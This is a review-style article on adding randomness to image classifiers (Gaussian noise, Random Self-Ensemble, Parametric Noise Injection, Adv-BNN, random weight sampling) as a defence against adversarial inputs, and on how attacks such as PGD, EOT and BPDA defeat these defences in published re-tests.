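# Randomness in neural networks as a defence against adversarial inputs: Gaussian noise, random pruning and randomised ensembles

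## Adversarial inputs, randomised classifiers and how they are attacked

An adversarial input is an ordinary input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to see. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures of a bagel that look identical, but a network labels the altered one a piano. Most neural networks in practical use have this weakness, and so do simpler models such as logistic regression.

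Researchers have tried many ways to remove neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial inputs. From 2017 on, some proposed adding randomness each time the network classifies an image. The defender adds noise to the image, resizes it by a random amount, switches off a random set of neurons, or passes the image to one of several trained copies of the network, chosen at random. The attacker must choose an altered image before these random choices are made. How much this uncertainty helps the defender depends on what the attacker knows and may change.

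### Budgets and attackers

An attacker with no limits can defeat any network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into flat grey. Claims of robustness therefore come with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually measure the change, δ, by its ℓ∞ norm or its ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).

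A typical budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8, so a 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write this budget as 0.031. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Both budgets come from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

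An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so an attacker who changes every number by the full 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could move a single number across half its range or move all of them by a little over 2/255. Neither norm matches human eyesight exactly, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, decline to say which is best.

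Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a defended network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. A weak attack leaves it high, and a stronger one can lower it later, as has happened repeatedly with randomised defences.

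Attacks differ in their goal and in what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it output a particular wrong label. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and a full description of the defence. If the defence is random, this attacker knows the distribution from which the defender draws but not the draw itself. A query-based or black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which are either the scores for every class or just the winning label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial input on a substitute network and then tries it on the real one.

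Researchers disagree about whether white-box attacks are realistic. Fenaux and colleagues call them unrealistic against most deployed systems because companies guard their weights. Ten years earlier, Carlini and Wagner had defended the white-box assumption, arguing that an attacker with query access can train a substitute model and transfer attacks from it to the target. Regardless of how realistic white-box attacks are, most of the early randomised defences were claimed to be secure against them.

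### How attackers find the change

The basic tool for attacking a classifier is the gradient of its loss. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ classifies an image x whose true label is y. During training, engineers use the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker increases the loss by using the gradient with respect to the image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

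x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every number in the image by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a crude step works using a linear model with a weight vector w. A change η to the input adds w·η to the model's output. If η = ε · sign(w), every term in that sum is positive, so for n inputs with weights of average size m the output shifts by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

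If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and with weights of similar size the typical shift is only about ε·m·√n. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, an aimed change has about 55 times the effect of a random one of the same size. This helps a defender add noise without ruining clean accuracy, but in a linear model, noise that averages to zero leaves the attacker's average shift unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a related point on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on the adversarial inputs themselves cut it to 17.9%.

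Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. The attacker usually starts from a random point within this range. Mądry and colleagues used α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images, and the runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD became the usual benchmark.

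The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. In its ℓ2 version it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), 0 )

where the Z values are the network's raw scores and t is the target class. The second term falls to zero once the target class has the highest score, after which only the size of the change matters. The attacker finds the constant c by binary search, looking for the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker writes the altered image as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises over w, which has no limits. Carlini and Wagner tried their attacks on defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They found an adversarial input for every image.

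### Adversarial training

The most obvious use of an attack is to train against it. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, the resulting network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training on attacked images lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and still left more than half of the attacked images misclassified.

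### What a randomised classifier is

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) defines a randomised classifier as one that maps an image x to a probability distribution m(x) over labels, rather than to a single label as an ordinary classifier does. The answer is sampled from m(x). The classifier's loss on an image is the probability of a wrong answer, and the attacker looks for the change within the budget that maximises this probability.

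A defender can use such a classifier in two ways, which are often confused. The defender can answer from a single draw, or run the network many times and return the average or the majority vote. Suppose that m(x) gives the right label 70% of the time. A single draw is then wrong 30% of the time, while a vote over many draws is almost always right. If an attack lowers the right label to 45%, with two other classes at 35% and 20%, a single draw is wrong 55% of the time, but the vote is still right. If the attack lowers the right label to 40% and raises a rival to 50%, the vote fails nearly every time, while a single draw is still right 40% of the time.

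A vote over very many random draws is in effect a fixed function of the image, so the attacker faces no real uncertainty. Any remaining protection comes from the averaged function being smoother than the original. Using a single draw for each answer keeps the uncertainty but lets the attacker try the same image again. If each try fools the network with probability 30%, ten independent tries will fool it at least once with probability 97%. The robust accuracy of a randomised defence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many draws each answer uses and how many tries the attacker gets.

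### Why randomness might help

The most principled argument comes from game theory. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

min over π of max over ρ of E[ L(M(θ), x + r, y) ]

The defender picks π, a distribution over modified networks M(θ), and the attacker picks ρ, a distribution over allowed changes r to the input. In such games, the best strategy is generally a mixed one, meaning that the player chooses at random with well-chosen odds, as in rock-paper-scissors.

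Choosing between two networks at random could help if one change to an image fools network A and another fools network B, but no change within the attacker's budget fools both. A defender who always uses the same network then loses every time, while one who tosses a coin to choose loses only half the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin. If some change within the budget does fool both networks, the coin toss gives no protection.

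*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) strengthens the general argument for randomised classifiers. It proves that the game has no duality gap, meaning that, up to an arbitrarily small error, the defender loses nothing by announcing its mixture of classifiers before the attacker responds. It also shows that both sides need to randomise. These results support randomness by showing that good mixtures exist, but they do not show that adding Gaussian noise or dropping neurons at random produces one.

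A related argument is that networks trained from different random initial weights have different weak spots. The evidence is mixed. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with inputs built on an independently initialised copy. Accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean inputs to 50.0% under seven-step PGD on the network itself, and to 64.2% when the same attack was built on the copy, so the transferred attack still caused about three fifths as large a drop. The difference was larger with the Carlini–Wagner loss, where accuracy was 46.8% under the direct attack and 78.7% under the transferred one. The weak spots therefore differ but overlap a good deal, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that networks of different designs often misclassify the same adversarial input. These figures also overstate the protection, since an attacker who knows that several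 copies are in use would build one input against all of them together.

Randomness also makes gradients noisy. FGSM and PGD use the gradient to determine which way to change each pixel. If the network changes from one run to the next, so does the gradient, and the directions an attacker computes for one draw may be wrong for the next. Dhillon and colleagues write that a randomly pruned model "has more freedom to deceive the adversary".

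This last argument is much weaker than the game-theoretic one, because mixing can lower the success of the best possible attack, while noise in the gradient only makes a good attack harder to find until someone works out how to remove the noise.

### Averaging the randomness away: EOT

The method for doing so already existed, and its inventors had built it for another purpose. Early adversarial images tended to stop working when someone printed them and photographed them from a new angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted inputs that would survive such changes, so they optimised over a whole distribution T of transformations t (rotations, rescalings, shifts in lighting, added noise) and not over a single view. They called this expectation over transformation (EOT). It rests on one identity:

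∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

The gradient of an expectation is the expectation of the gradient, because an expectation is a weighted sum and one can differentiate a sum term by term. The attacker usually cannot compute this expected gradient exactly but can estimate it by drawing a few transformations and averaging the gradients computed under each. The attacker then uses the average to take a PGD step, and draws new transformations for the next step.

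"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" is best known for a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. A less famous experiment in the paper bears more directly on randomised defences. It used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each assigned a random target class, and adversarial versions of them designed to still fool the classifier after random rescaling, rotation, brightening or darkening, shifting and Gaussian noise. Averaged over 1,000 new random transformations per picture, the classifier output the target class 96.4% of the time.

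The mathematics is the same whether the random transformation happens inside a defence or in front of a camera. Dhillon and colleagues themselves describe an attacker who averages gradients over many random prunings. Randomness still makes the attack harder. Averaging over k draws takes k times the computation, and Athalye and colleagues, who made the adversarial turtle, found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, which can matter when only small changes are allowed.

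### Going round broken gradients: BPDA

Some defences have no useful gradient to average. Rounding is the simplest case: its graph is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero and backpropagation returns nothing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way round this, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defence applies a processing step g before the classifier f, and g leaves the image looking roughly as it did, g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the real g forwards. On the way back, the attacker pretends that g did nothing:

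∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f, evaluated at the point g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps. The same method works for a non-differentiable layer anywhere in the network, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function close to it. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes works far worse or fails, because the attacker is then attacking a different network. For a defence that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines BPDA with EOT.

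### The 2018 study

Athalye and colleagues developed these tools to re-test nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker but the adversarial inputs still exist. They sort the causes into shattered gradients (missing or incorrect, as with rounding), stochastic gradients (from randomness at test time) and vanishing or exploding gradients (from very long chains of computation).

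The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Three of the six used randomness (randomly pruning neurons, resizing images or transforming images), and all three dropped to 0% accuracy. Defense-GAN, the one partly broken, replaces each image with a close match from an image generator, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training, and the study could not show that either was weaker than claimed. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, close to the figure they had published.

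Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, is a good example of a flawed evaluation. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-step scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers attacked it with their own method and measured 50% robust accuracy, or 80% after adversarial training. BPDA, with a smooth ramp in place of the steps, reduced these figures to 0% and 30%, and the latter is worse than adversarial training achieves without any encoding. The designers' own results had contained a clue that the evaluation was flawed. Adversarial inputs from a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack with far more information had lowered it only to 80%.

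The study lists that pattern among five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none.
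- A larger budget does not bring more success.

The authors admit that the list may not cover every case, and later critics raised the same objection. Their other advice has held up better. They recommend testing a defence against an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. They also do not count an attacker's computing time as protection. If an adversarial input takes ten seconds to make on one network and one second on another, and both are otherwise equally robust, the slower one is no safer. By that standard, the extra computing time that EOT requires does not make a randomised defence any safer.

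Adversarial training remains in use. Fenaux and colleagues call it robust training and list it as one of the three main empirical approaches, alongside detecting adversarial inputs and cleaning them. Defended models are still less accurate on unaltered images. The 66 defended CIFAR-10 models that Fenaux and colleagues tested from RobustBench, not all of them adversarially trained, averaged 87.72%, compared with 94.02% for 12 undefended models.

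## Gaussian noise in the input and in every layer: Random Self-Ensemble

The simplest way to use Gaussian noise against adversarial inputs is to add it only to the training images. Each time the network trains on an image, a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. The network learns to give the same label to many noisy copies of the image. The noise stops when training ends, so an attacker can compute the network's gradients exactly.

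Training with noise helps a little. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST test, it barely changed the error under FGSM. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) reports better results for a version that combines noise of σ = 0.05, on pixel values between 0 and 1, with a modified activation function. On VGG16, a 16-layer image network, this version raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 9% to 48% under one setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack. On a smaller network for STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, it did worse than no defence.

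### Adding noise to a finished network

An engineer can also add noise only when the network classifies an image, without changing the training. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) tested this in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, against an attacker who did not expect the noise. They searched for the smallest changes to images that fooled a network, which reduced its accuracy to 0%, and then disturbed the altered images before classifying them. Accuracy recovered to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and image compression worked about equally well, so the size of the disturbance mattered more than its type.

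The recovery is possible because an attack designed to make the smallest change leaves the image just across the border between two classes, and random noise often moves it back. Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that the network's output curves about ten times as sharply around adversarial inputs as around the originals, which makes the wrong label easy to change with noise.

An attacker who expects noise can push an input further past the decision boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a Gaussian defence against an attacker who wrongly assumed Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. Accuracy still fell to 23.8% when the attacker was allowed one step of adaptation, and to 0% when the number of steps was unlimited.

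Adding noise to the weights of a trained network does no better. Dhillon and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every weight of a trained CIFAR-10 network and saw no significant gain in robustness. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) compared noise on the pixels with noise in the weights of an ImageNet network and found that pixel noise worked best overall. But they generated all their adversarial inputs on the undefended network, so their results apply only to an attacker who does not know about the noise.

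A network trained without noise also tolerates very little of it. Potdevin and colleagues chose σ = 2.46, on the 0–255 scale, as the best setting that kept 99% of the network's correct answers on clean images. Liu and colleagues' defence uses σ = 51, about twenty times as much, and a network can work under that much noise only if it has trained with it.

### How Random Self-Ensemble works

Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) puts a noise layer in front of every convolution layer, a layer that slides small filters across an image. The noise layer adds fresh Gaussian noise to each number it receives. Liu and colleagues use σ = 0.2 for noise on the image and σ = 0.1 for noise inside the network. They keep the noise on during both training and use.

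To train the network, the engineer repeats three steps:

1. Pick a training image x with its label y.
2. Draw fresh noise ε for every noise layer.
3. Run the noisy network, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights w, and update w.

To classify an image, the defender does the following:

1. Draw fresh noise for every noise layer, run the network and record its probability for each class.
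2. Repeat this n times and add up the probabilities.
3. Output the class with the largest total.

The name comes from the second procedure. An ensemble is a group of networks that classify together. Ensembles tend to be more robust than single networks, but they take a lot of storage. Liu and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, an older ImageNet network that takes up 240 megabytes, so a hundred copies would need 24 gigabytes. RSE stores one set of weights and gets a different network from each draw of the noise.

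Clean accuracy stops improving at about ten draws, although the main experiments use 50. Averaging 50 draws beat a single draw by about eight percentage points under weaker attacks, but a single draw did better under the strongest ones, as happens when most of the noisy networks are wrong.

### Why the averaged network should be accurate

Liu and colleagues give two mathematical arguments for RSE. The first concerns clean accuracy. Training minimises the average loss of the individual noisy networks, but the defender uses their averaged prediction, and doing well at one might not mean doing well at the other. Jensen's inequality connects the two. Write f_ε(x)_y for the probability that the network with noise ε gives to the right label. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and because that function curves upwards,

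E[ −log f_ε(x)_y ] ≥ −log E[ f_ε(x)_y ]

Training minimises the left side, and the right side is the loss of the averaged network. Suppose that one draw gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.204. The averaged probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693. The mean loss is an upper bound on the averaged network's loss, so reducing the mean lowers that bound.

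The argument is sound up to this point. Liu and colleagues then replace the true label y with the predicted label ŷ. The inequality still holds, since ŷ has the highest average probability by definition, but the bounded quantity now measures the network's confidence in its own answer. That confidence can be high when the answer is wrong, so the bound with the true label is the useful one. Both bounds concern images from the same source as the training set, with no attacker involved. They explain why RSE keeps its clean accuracy but not why it is robust, which the second argument addresses.

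### Whether noise limits the slope

The second argument uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there. Let ℓ(ε) be the loss when the noise is ε. The noise averages to zero, so the slope term drops out, and for small noise

E[ ℓ(ε) ] ≈ ℓ(0) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise, and its trace Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. So training with noise is roughly the same as training without it and adding a penalty for curvature to the loss.

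Liu and colleagues then replace the trace with the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the input changes. A small Lipschitz constant would protect the network, because a small change to the image could then change the loss only a little. But the trace measures curvature and the Lipschitz constant measures slope, and either can be large when the other is small. If the loss is linear, ℓ = w·x, every second derivative is zero, so the penalty is zero however steep the slope. Goodfellow and colleagues used this same linear model to explain why adversarial inputs exist.

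To make the replacement, Liu and colleagues assume that the loss is convex, meaning that it does not curve downwards in any direction. The loss of a deep network curves up in some directions and down in others, and these curvatures can cancel in the trace. Even a convex loss would not justify the replacement, because a straight line is convex and has zero curvature however steep it is. The expansion also requires small noise, but noise of σ = 0.2 on the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 11, more than six times the length of a change that moves every number by the full 8/255.

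There is a better case for the conclusion than the one in the paper. A network like VGG16 consists of many linear pieces joined together. Within one piece, and with two classes, the usual training loss has

Tr(H) = p(1 − p) · ‖g‖²

where p is the probability of the right label and g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The slope does appear here, so noise does penalise it, but mostly where the network is unsure. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a confident network can keep steep slopes at little cost. Noisy training plausibly makes a network smoother near the borders between classes, which is a weaker and vaguer claim than a limit on its Lipschitz constant.

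### What the reported results measure

Liu and colleagues tested RSE with the Carlini–Wagner attack at several fixed values of its constant c. The table gives the accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 as c rises. The middle column gives results for noise added only during training, with the modified activation function.

| c | RSE | Noise in training only | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.00% | 75.06% | 30.38% |
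| 0.03 | 86.06% | 47.93% | 8.93% |
| 0.06 | 79.44% | 30.94% | 5.06% |
| 0.1 | 67.19% | 20.69% | 3.56% |
| 0.2 | 34.75% | 13.50% | 2.19% |

RSE is far ahead at every setting of c, but c sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small, and is not a perturbation budget. When c is low, the attack may settle for a tiny change that does not fool the network, although a slightly larger one would. This happens in the last column, where an undefended network keeps 30% accuracy at c = 0.01. Carlini and Wagner themselves had searched for a suitable c for each image.

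A sweep over c therefore shows how quickly a defence's accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, but not its robust accuracy at a fixed budget. The same c also produces changes of different sizes on different networks. At c = 0.4, Dziedzic and Krishnan measured an average ℓ2 change of 0.63 against RSE and 0.57 against an adversarially trained network, which put RSE at a disadvantage in that comparison.

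Liu and colleagues also report that, at an average ℓ2 change of 0.21, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on the undefended network and about 20% of the time on RSE. Spread evenly over the image, this change is about 1/255 per pixel value, an eighth of the usual ℓ∞ limit.

Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the randomisation procedure, and they adapted the attack's objective to it using a method for attacking ensembles. This was a stricter test than many defences of the time received. In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, adversarial training with PGD did slightly better than RSE, but they claim that RSE has the advantage of speed, since adversarial training took about ten times as long.

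RSE did less well in re-tests with PGD. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked it with PGD and averaged each gradient over ten draws of the noise, which lowered its accuracy by about 10% more than ordinary PGD did. Using more draws had little further effect. In their tests on a small network, RSE did better than adversarial training under the Carlini–Wagner attack but worse under PGD. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) reports accuracy under PGD of 40% for RSE and 46.1% for adversarial training, though on different network designs. Gaussian noise did even worse at 8/255 in a 2019 re-test, described in the section on Hierarchical Random Switching.

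RSE makes a network harder to fool, but the evidence does not show that it works better than adversarial training. It also has no guarantee of robustness, although averaging over Gaussian noise can provide one, as the next section explains.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of using noise only at inference or only in training. Clean accuracy was about 20% when noise was added only at inference, while a network trained with noise but run without it did worse than full RSE under weak attacks. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adding noise to every layer worked better than adding it only to the first layer or only to the inner layers. Their best results came from combining RSE with adversarial training, and most later work on noise also uses adversarial training.

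### Letting the network choose its own noise

RSE's noise levels are settings that an engineer has to find by trial and error. Rakin and colleagues made them part of training. Their Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) replaces each weight v in a layer with

v + α·η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here σ is the spread of the weights in that layer, and α is one number per layer that the network learns along with its other parameters. The same formula can add noise to the image or to the numbers passing between layers.

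With ordinary training, the network learns to remove the noise. On CIFAR-10, every α shrank below 0.01 and accuracy under PGD was 0%. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined PNI with adversarial training and kept the noise on while generating the training attacks. The noise still hurts, but it can now also help by disrupting the attack. In the first five layers, α settled between 0.05 and 0.77, and in most of the others it stayed close to zero.

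A weakness of this set-up is that the training attack computes each gradient from one draw of the noise. The network may learn noise levels that make these single-draw gradients misleading, which would not stop an attacker who averages gradients over many draws.

Rakin and colleagues' own figures support this. With ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, and seven steps of PGD at 8/255, adversarial training without noise gave 39.14% robust accuracy and PNI gave 45.94%. Switching off the noise in the trained PNI network lowered robust accuracy to 31.45% and left clean accuracy about the same. The noise therefore added about 14 points, but without it the PNI weights were almost eight points less robust than those from plain adversarial training. The PNI weights also fell short of plain adversarial training in this way in six of the seven network sizes they tried. The exception was the deepest network,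 with 56 layers, where the PNI weights without noise reached 41.6%, against 40.1% for plain adversarial training.

"Parametric Noise Injection" considers whether the gain came only from obfuscated gradients and concludes that it did not, because PNI showed none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues and kept its lead over adversarial training when the number of PGD steps was raised to 100. The second reason is weak. If each step follows the sign of a single noisy gradient, extra steps mostly add random movement. Averaging many gradients before each step improves the direction.

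Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, did average gradients over several draws. They adversarially trained each network with and without PNI, then attacked it with ten-step PGD. They averaged each gradient over 25 draws for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, and over five for DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000 classes. The table shows robust accuracy for PNI with one α per layer.

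| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

In every row, PNI does better than no noise when the attacker doesn't average, but worse when the attacker does. Popovic and colleagues tried several other noise placements, and all of them did worse than the network without noise under averaged PGD. Because PNI passes the five-sign checklist, they recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

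PNI did raise clean accuracy, for example from 78.12% to 82.02% for ResNet-50 at 4/255. Adversarial training against a weaker attack would be expected to raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so a likely explanation is that the noise weakened the attacks PNI trained on.

### Random weights: Adv-BNN

Two of RSE's designers, Xuanqing Liu and Cho-Jui Hsieh, had meanwhile moved from noise between the layers to noise in the weights. *Adv-BNN* (2018) starts from a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. To classify an image, the defender draws several complete sets of weights and averages their predictions. Training follows the min-max scheme of adversarial training, with distributions in place of fixed weights. The paper reports significant improvements over RSE and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and a 143-class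 subset of ImageNet.

The PGD attack in these experiments drew new weights at each step and used the gradient from that one draw. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the STL-10 experiment with the designers' trained networks and then averaged the gradient over several draws. At a budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN's robust accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. This was close to the 30.6% of an ordinary adversarially trained network, which Zimmermann had tuned more carefully than the original baseline. At 0.07, Adv-BNN's accuracy fell from 21.1% to 8.6%, below the ordinary network's 10.8%.

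Zimmermann then used the averaged attack in training too. The retrained Adv-BNN had 31.2% and 13.4% accuracy under this attack at the two budgets, slightly ahead of the ordinary network at both. Zimmermann thinks this lead may come from the choice of settings. Retraining also removed Adv-BNN's advantage on clean images, where its accuracy dropped from 59.9% to 53.2%. As with PNI, the noise had raised clean accuracy by weakening the training attack.

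*Learn2Perturb* (2020), which proposes another defence with learned noise, provides contrary evidence. It averaged each PGD gradient over 80 draws on CIFAR-10, more than either re-test, and still measured accuracies of 48.65% for PNI, 51.19% for Adv-BNN and 53.34% for its own method. These figures were respectable for 2020 and suggest that averaging does not defeat such networks, as one would expect if most of their robustness comes from adversarial training. The re-tests by Popovic and colleagues and by Zimmermann are more informative about whether the noise adds anything, because each compares the noisy network with an adversarially trained one without noise.

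Researchers also disagree about where noise helps most. Rakin and colleagues found that noise in the weights worked better than noise in the activations, the values passed between layers, but Dziedzic and Krishnan found the opposite. They point out that a network has about ten times as many activations as weights, and that the activations vary about ten times as much, so they can tolerate more noise. Their weight noise had no effect at σ = 0.01, and at σ = 0.02 it reduced a network trained without it to chance accuracy.

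### Keeping the noise from shrinking

In PNI, the learned noise vanished from most layers. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (Ma, Dong and Xu, 2023) prevents this. Its network multiplies the inputs to an early layer by random weights W = μ + σδ, where δ is standard Gaussian noise and μ and σ are learned. Whenever the values of σ add up to less than a fixed minimum, the training procedure raises them. Ma and colleagues derive this minimum from the angle between two sets of random weights, and choose it so that gradients from two draws tend to point in different directions. They also set an upper limit to protect clean accuracy.

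Random weights improved robustness much more when σ had a minimum. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 52.16% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Random weights without the minimum raised this only to 54.59%, because σ fell almost to zero. With the minimum, robust accuracy was 69.48%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly.

However, the pattern across attacks is suspicious. Without random weights, the network's accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger, as expected, from 56.70% under one-step FGSM to 52.16% under PGD and 47.69% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks meant to be stronger than PGD. With random weights, accuracy rose instead, from 66.49% under FGSM to 69.48% under PGD and 73.56% under AutoAttack. One-step attacks doing more damage than iterative ones is the first of the five signs of obfuscated gradients.

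The attack procedure probably explains this. In Ma and colleagues' white-box test, the attacker draws δ once, builds the adversarial input against that frozen network, and then faces a network with a new δ. A stronger attack fits the frozen network more closely, which may make it fit the next one less well. The test measures how badly attacks transfer between two draws of δ, and the minimum on σ is meant to make them transfer badly. Averaging over δ would make the attack a much harder test, and without such a test we can infer little from the 69.48% about robust accuracy against an adaptive attack.

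Averaging also has limits against a defence that answers from a single draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of defences that clean images with a generative model, describes EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because the attacker optimises the input against the average network but the defence processes it with one particular draw. The study found that the averaged gradient matched a given draw's true gradient only slightly better than another draw's gradient did. Such a defence can therefore score higher against EOT than against an attacker who knows the draw. Some of that difference is real protection, but the protection shrinks if the attacker can submit the same image many times.

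### Noise since 2025

Researchers still propose the basic defence. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) trains networks on images with Gaussian noise and adds a little more noise to adversarial inputs at test time to distort the attacker's careful changes. Dziedzic and Krishnan's attacker defeated the same idea by assuming there would be noise.

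*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) changes the shape of the noise. It records how a network's internal activations differ between clean and altered images, then adds noise that varies most in those directions. This noise beat ordinary unstructured noise across a wide range of attacks, and noise fitted to one attack often helped against others. Square, a query-based attack, was an exception to the general pattern, and the paper recommends tests with more attacks of that type.

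*Faults That Fortify* (2026) returns to using noise only in training. The noise comes from running graphics processors below their normal voltage, which causes random errors during training and requires no extra computation. The paper acknowledges that EOT can recover usable gradients from a randomised network and that too much noise lowers clean accuracy. The finished network has no randomness for an attacker to average away, so any robustness it shows must come from its weights.

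## Gaussian noise with a proven guarantee: randomised smoothing

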